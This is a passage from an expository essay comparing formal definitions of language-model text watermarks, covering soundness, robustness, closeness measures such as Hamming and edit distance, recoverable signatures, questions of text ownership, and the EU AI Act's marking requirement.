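The proof uses each property at a different step. Soundness ensures that the 20 keys the provider never used for this customer detect nothing. Robustness ensures that each copied block triggers its own key. Undetectability prevents the customer from telling which blocks carry which bit, so the copied blocks cover the positions as a random sample would.

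Because the properties are separate, Cohen and colleagues can drop undetectability and see exactly which step fails. A customer who can recognise the keys might keep only the blocks that carry the first bit. The guarantee then holds only if the text includes nearly everything the model wrote for that customer. This result is weak, but it applies to schemes that are not undetectable, which a theorem about faithful watermarks would not cover. No known scheme for ordinary prose is faithful to an exact ideal, so the list is more useful to a designer who wants to build something today.

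### What a single ground truth adds

Song and Shahabi argue that the ideal should come first because it gives every scheme a common standard. They criticise the block condition for using a separate rule for each exchange instead of a single function of the whole ledger. This criticism is not quite fair, because the condition takes all the prompts and responses as input and adds up the matching blocks across them. A text that borrows two blocks from each of three responses can therefore meet a threshold of six. Song and Shahabi's mechanism can't express this rule, because it compares a text with one passage from one response at a time.

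The two approaches differ in an important way when a text does not meet the condition. Cohen and colleagues state only when the detector must find the mark, and they allow it to find the mark in other texts too. Neither robustness nor soundness therefore covers an essay by someone who read a model's draft and kept half a block of it. With an ideal mechanism, the designer must either specify a verdict on this essay or explicitly leave it open by choosing different lower and upper mechanisms.

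An ideal functionality must specify an answer for every text, which exposes hidden assumptions. Song and Shahabi found through comparison with an ideal that a detector can accept text edited beyond the promised tolerance, and that faithfulness is impossible if users can query the detector in the middle of a block. A designer could have added either point to a list of properties, but the list would not have prompted the designer to look for it.

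The common standard makes comparison easier only up to a point. If one scheme accepts every text that another accepts and more, it is more inclusive. But one scheme may tolerate more substitutions while another recognises shorter passages, so that neither accepts everything the other does. We can use the ledger to see exactly where they disagree, but someone still has to decide which disagreement matters more.

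### Which texts count as the same?

The closeness predicate is the hardest choice in either style. Hopper and colleagues show that it can determine whether secure marking is possible. Suppose the objects are random bit strings and "similar" means differing in at most 10 bits. Then for any scheme that changes at most 10 bits to add a mark, an attacker can make the detector fail with a probability of about 1 in 2,000. They also use an imaginary oracle to construct an artificial measure of similarity under which secure marking is possible. The first result doesn't apply to a language-model watermark, because the mark is added as the model writes, so there is no unmarked original close to the marked text.

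Suppose the model writes "The committee postponed the vote until Tuesday". The table compares this sentence with five others, counting whole words. The Hamming column compares the first seven words position by position. Edit distance counts the words someone would have to insert, delete or replace.

| Candidate | Hamming distance | Edit distance | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee delayed the vote until Tuesday | 1 | 1 | Yes |
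| Yesterday the committee postponed the vote until Tuesday | 7 | 1 | Nearly |
| The committee postponed the vote until Thursday | 1 | 1 | No |
| Members put off their decision until Tuesday | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Der Ausschuss verschob die Abstimmung auf Dienstag | 7 | 7 | Yes |

Hamming distance has the strongest constructions, including ideal pseudorandom codes and robust signatures, but inserting a single word at the start of a text defeats it by shifting every later word. Edit distance counts that insertion as one change. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), by Golowich and Moitra, achieves robustness under edit distance by treating each symbol as the number of a position in a hidden codeword. If the symbol 37 appears anywhere in the text, the decoder records a 1 at position 37. An inserted symbol can therefore add one wrong entry, but it can't shift the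 others.

This requires a large alphabet and very unpredictable text. The definition of robustness also requires the editor to choose a method before the provider draws its key, so it doesn't cover an editor who adapts to earlier responses. Cohen and colleagues conjecture that the scheme withstands such editors. The permuted code of Christ, Golowich and colleagues doesn't need a large alphabet.

The paraphrase in the fourth row changes five of the seven words. If each word is one token and its binary code looks random, replacing a word changes about half its bits, so the paraphrase changes about 36 per cent of the bits overall. This is far beyond the limit for robust signatures. A code used only for detection could tolerate that many changes in coin-flip text, but probably not in ordinary prose.

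The German translation is a harder case because it shares no words with the original. A rule that only counts changed words and accepts this translation must also accept every other seven-word sentence. Better coding cannot change that, so the designer needs a different kind of predicate.

One option is to define closeness by a set of allowed transformations. Hopper and colleagues consider attackers who can use only certain transformations, such as resizing an image, and Fairoze and colleagues build a set of allowed ones into their definitions. For text, the set could include a particular translation program. The ideal mechanism could then run the program on every passage in the ledger and compare the results with the submitted text. This rule would miss the same paragraph translated by hand, because a human translator would choose different words. A real detector would have no ledger, so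 the mark would have to be in something that survives translation, such as the order of the text's points.

Similarity of meaning would cover both the paraphrase and the translation, but no construction has a proven guarantee for it. It is also a doubtful test of copying. A reporter who attended the meeting could write the fourth sentence without seeing the model's, and the sentence would still be attributed to the model. A student could copy the model's sentence and change only the day, and the copy would not be attributed to the model because its meaning had changed. If the designer uses quality instead of meaning, the impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues also applies, under its assumptions.

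### Can a person decide instead?

Lin and colleagues doubt that any single predicate can settle attribution, and classroom rules show why. One teacher may let students use a model to improve their wording while another forbids it, so the same two texts could be acceptable in one class and not in the other. A fixed predicate that depends only on the texts would give the same result for both classes.

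A recoverable signature gives each teacher the original passage, so they can apply the rules of their own class. If several people have revised a text using different watermarked models, a reader with all the verification keys might be able to trace it back through each version. Recovering the original is more useful than getting a verdict alone, because it lets the designer choose a fairly generous predicate and rely on people to dismiss the matches that don't matter.

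But a person can only judge what the detector finds. If the predicate rejects a text, there is nothing to recover, so the teacher never learns that the translated paragraph came from the model. Recovery helps when a predicate is too broad but not when it is too narrow, which is the more common problem because current schemes have low tolerance.

The recovered passage can also mislead. Suppose a student writes an opening section, asks the model to repeat it and continue, and hands in the whole response. The continuation contains a signature on the opening section. With two-block windows, the detector accepts the text and returns the opening as the model's words, because the model did output them. The teacher sees two identical passages and no sign that the student wrote the text first. Lin and colleagues write that recovery would show that a student had really seen the model's text. It does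 show that here, but it doesn't show who wrote the text. Another student might have found a model's response on a website without knowing where it came from.

### Whose text is it?

Song and Shahabi interpret a positive verdict as the provider's claim to own the text, which goes further than resemblance. They call the ledger an "uncontroversial gold standard", but the rule that decides which parts belong to the provider is controversial, even if the record of what the model wrote is not. The objection is that a precise definition can make a disputed judgement look like a technical fact.

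The test based on improbability measures how much chance went into a text. This is a good way to rule out that someone else had already written it, but a poor measure of effort or originality, which are what people usually argue about in disputes over ownership. If a user asks for 200 random bits, the model's answer is improbable enough to count as the provider's. If a user asks for the proof of a difficult theorem and the model gives the same proof word for word every time, the proof has a probability close to 1 and does not count, even though most people would say that the model contributed more in this case.

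Even the owner's identity is open. Lin and colleagues allow the person who wrote the prompt to hold the watermarking key, for example an artist who wants credit for a generated work. The mathematics is the same whether the provider or the artist holds the key, so it is no basis for choosing between them.

Song and Shahabi reply that an explicit rule lets people check whether its verdicts are reasonable. The random-bits and proof examples support them, since anyone can work out both verdicts from the rule before a scheme exists. A list of properties contains the same decision, usually as a minimum entropy below which robustness does not apply. Readers tend to take that minimum as a technical limit on what a scheme can detect, and are less likely to notice that it also determines whose text goes unclaimed. The ideal functionality makes the choice easier to dispute, at least for people who can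 read the definition. For everyone else, a provider could publish its mechanism's verdicts on a few dozen ordinary cases, such as a proofread letter, a translated paragraph and a continued story.

The law is currently less precise than either style of specification. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but it doesn't define those four terms. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this requirement from 2 August 2026, and the Commission's code of practice adds more detailed measures. The Act does contain something like a closeness predicate, since it exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. To turn this exemption into a selection rule,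 a provider would have to decide how much alteration is substantial, and whether a faithful translation of the user's own paragraph alters it at all.
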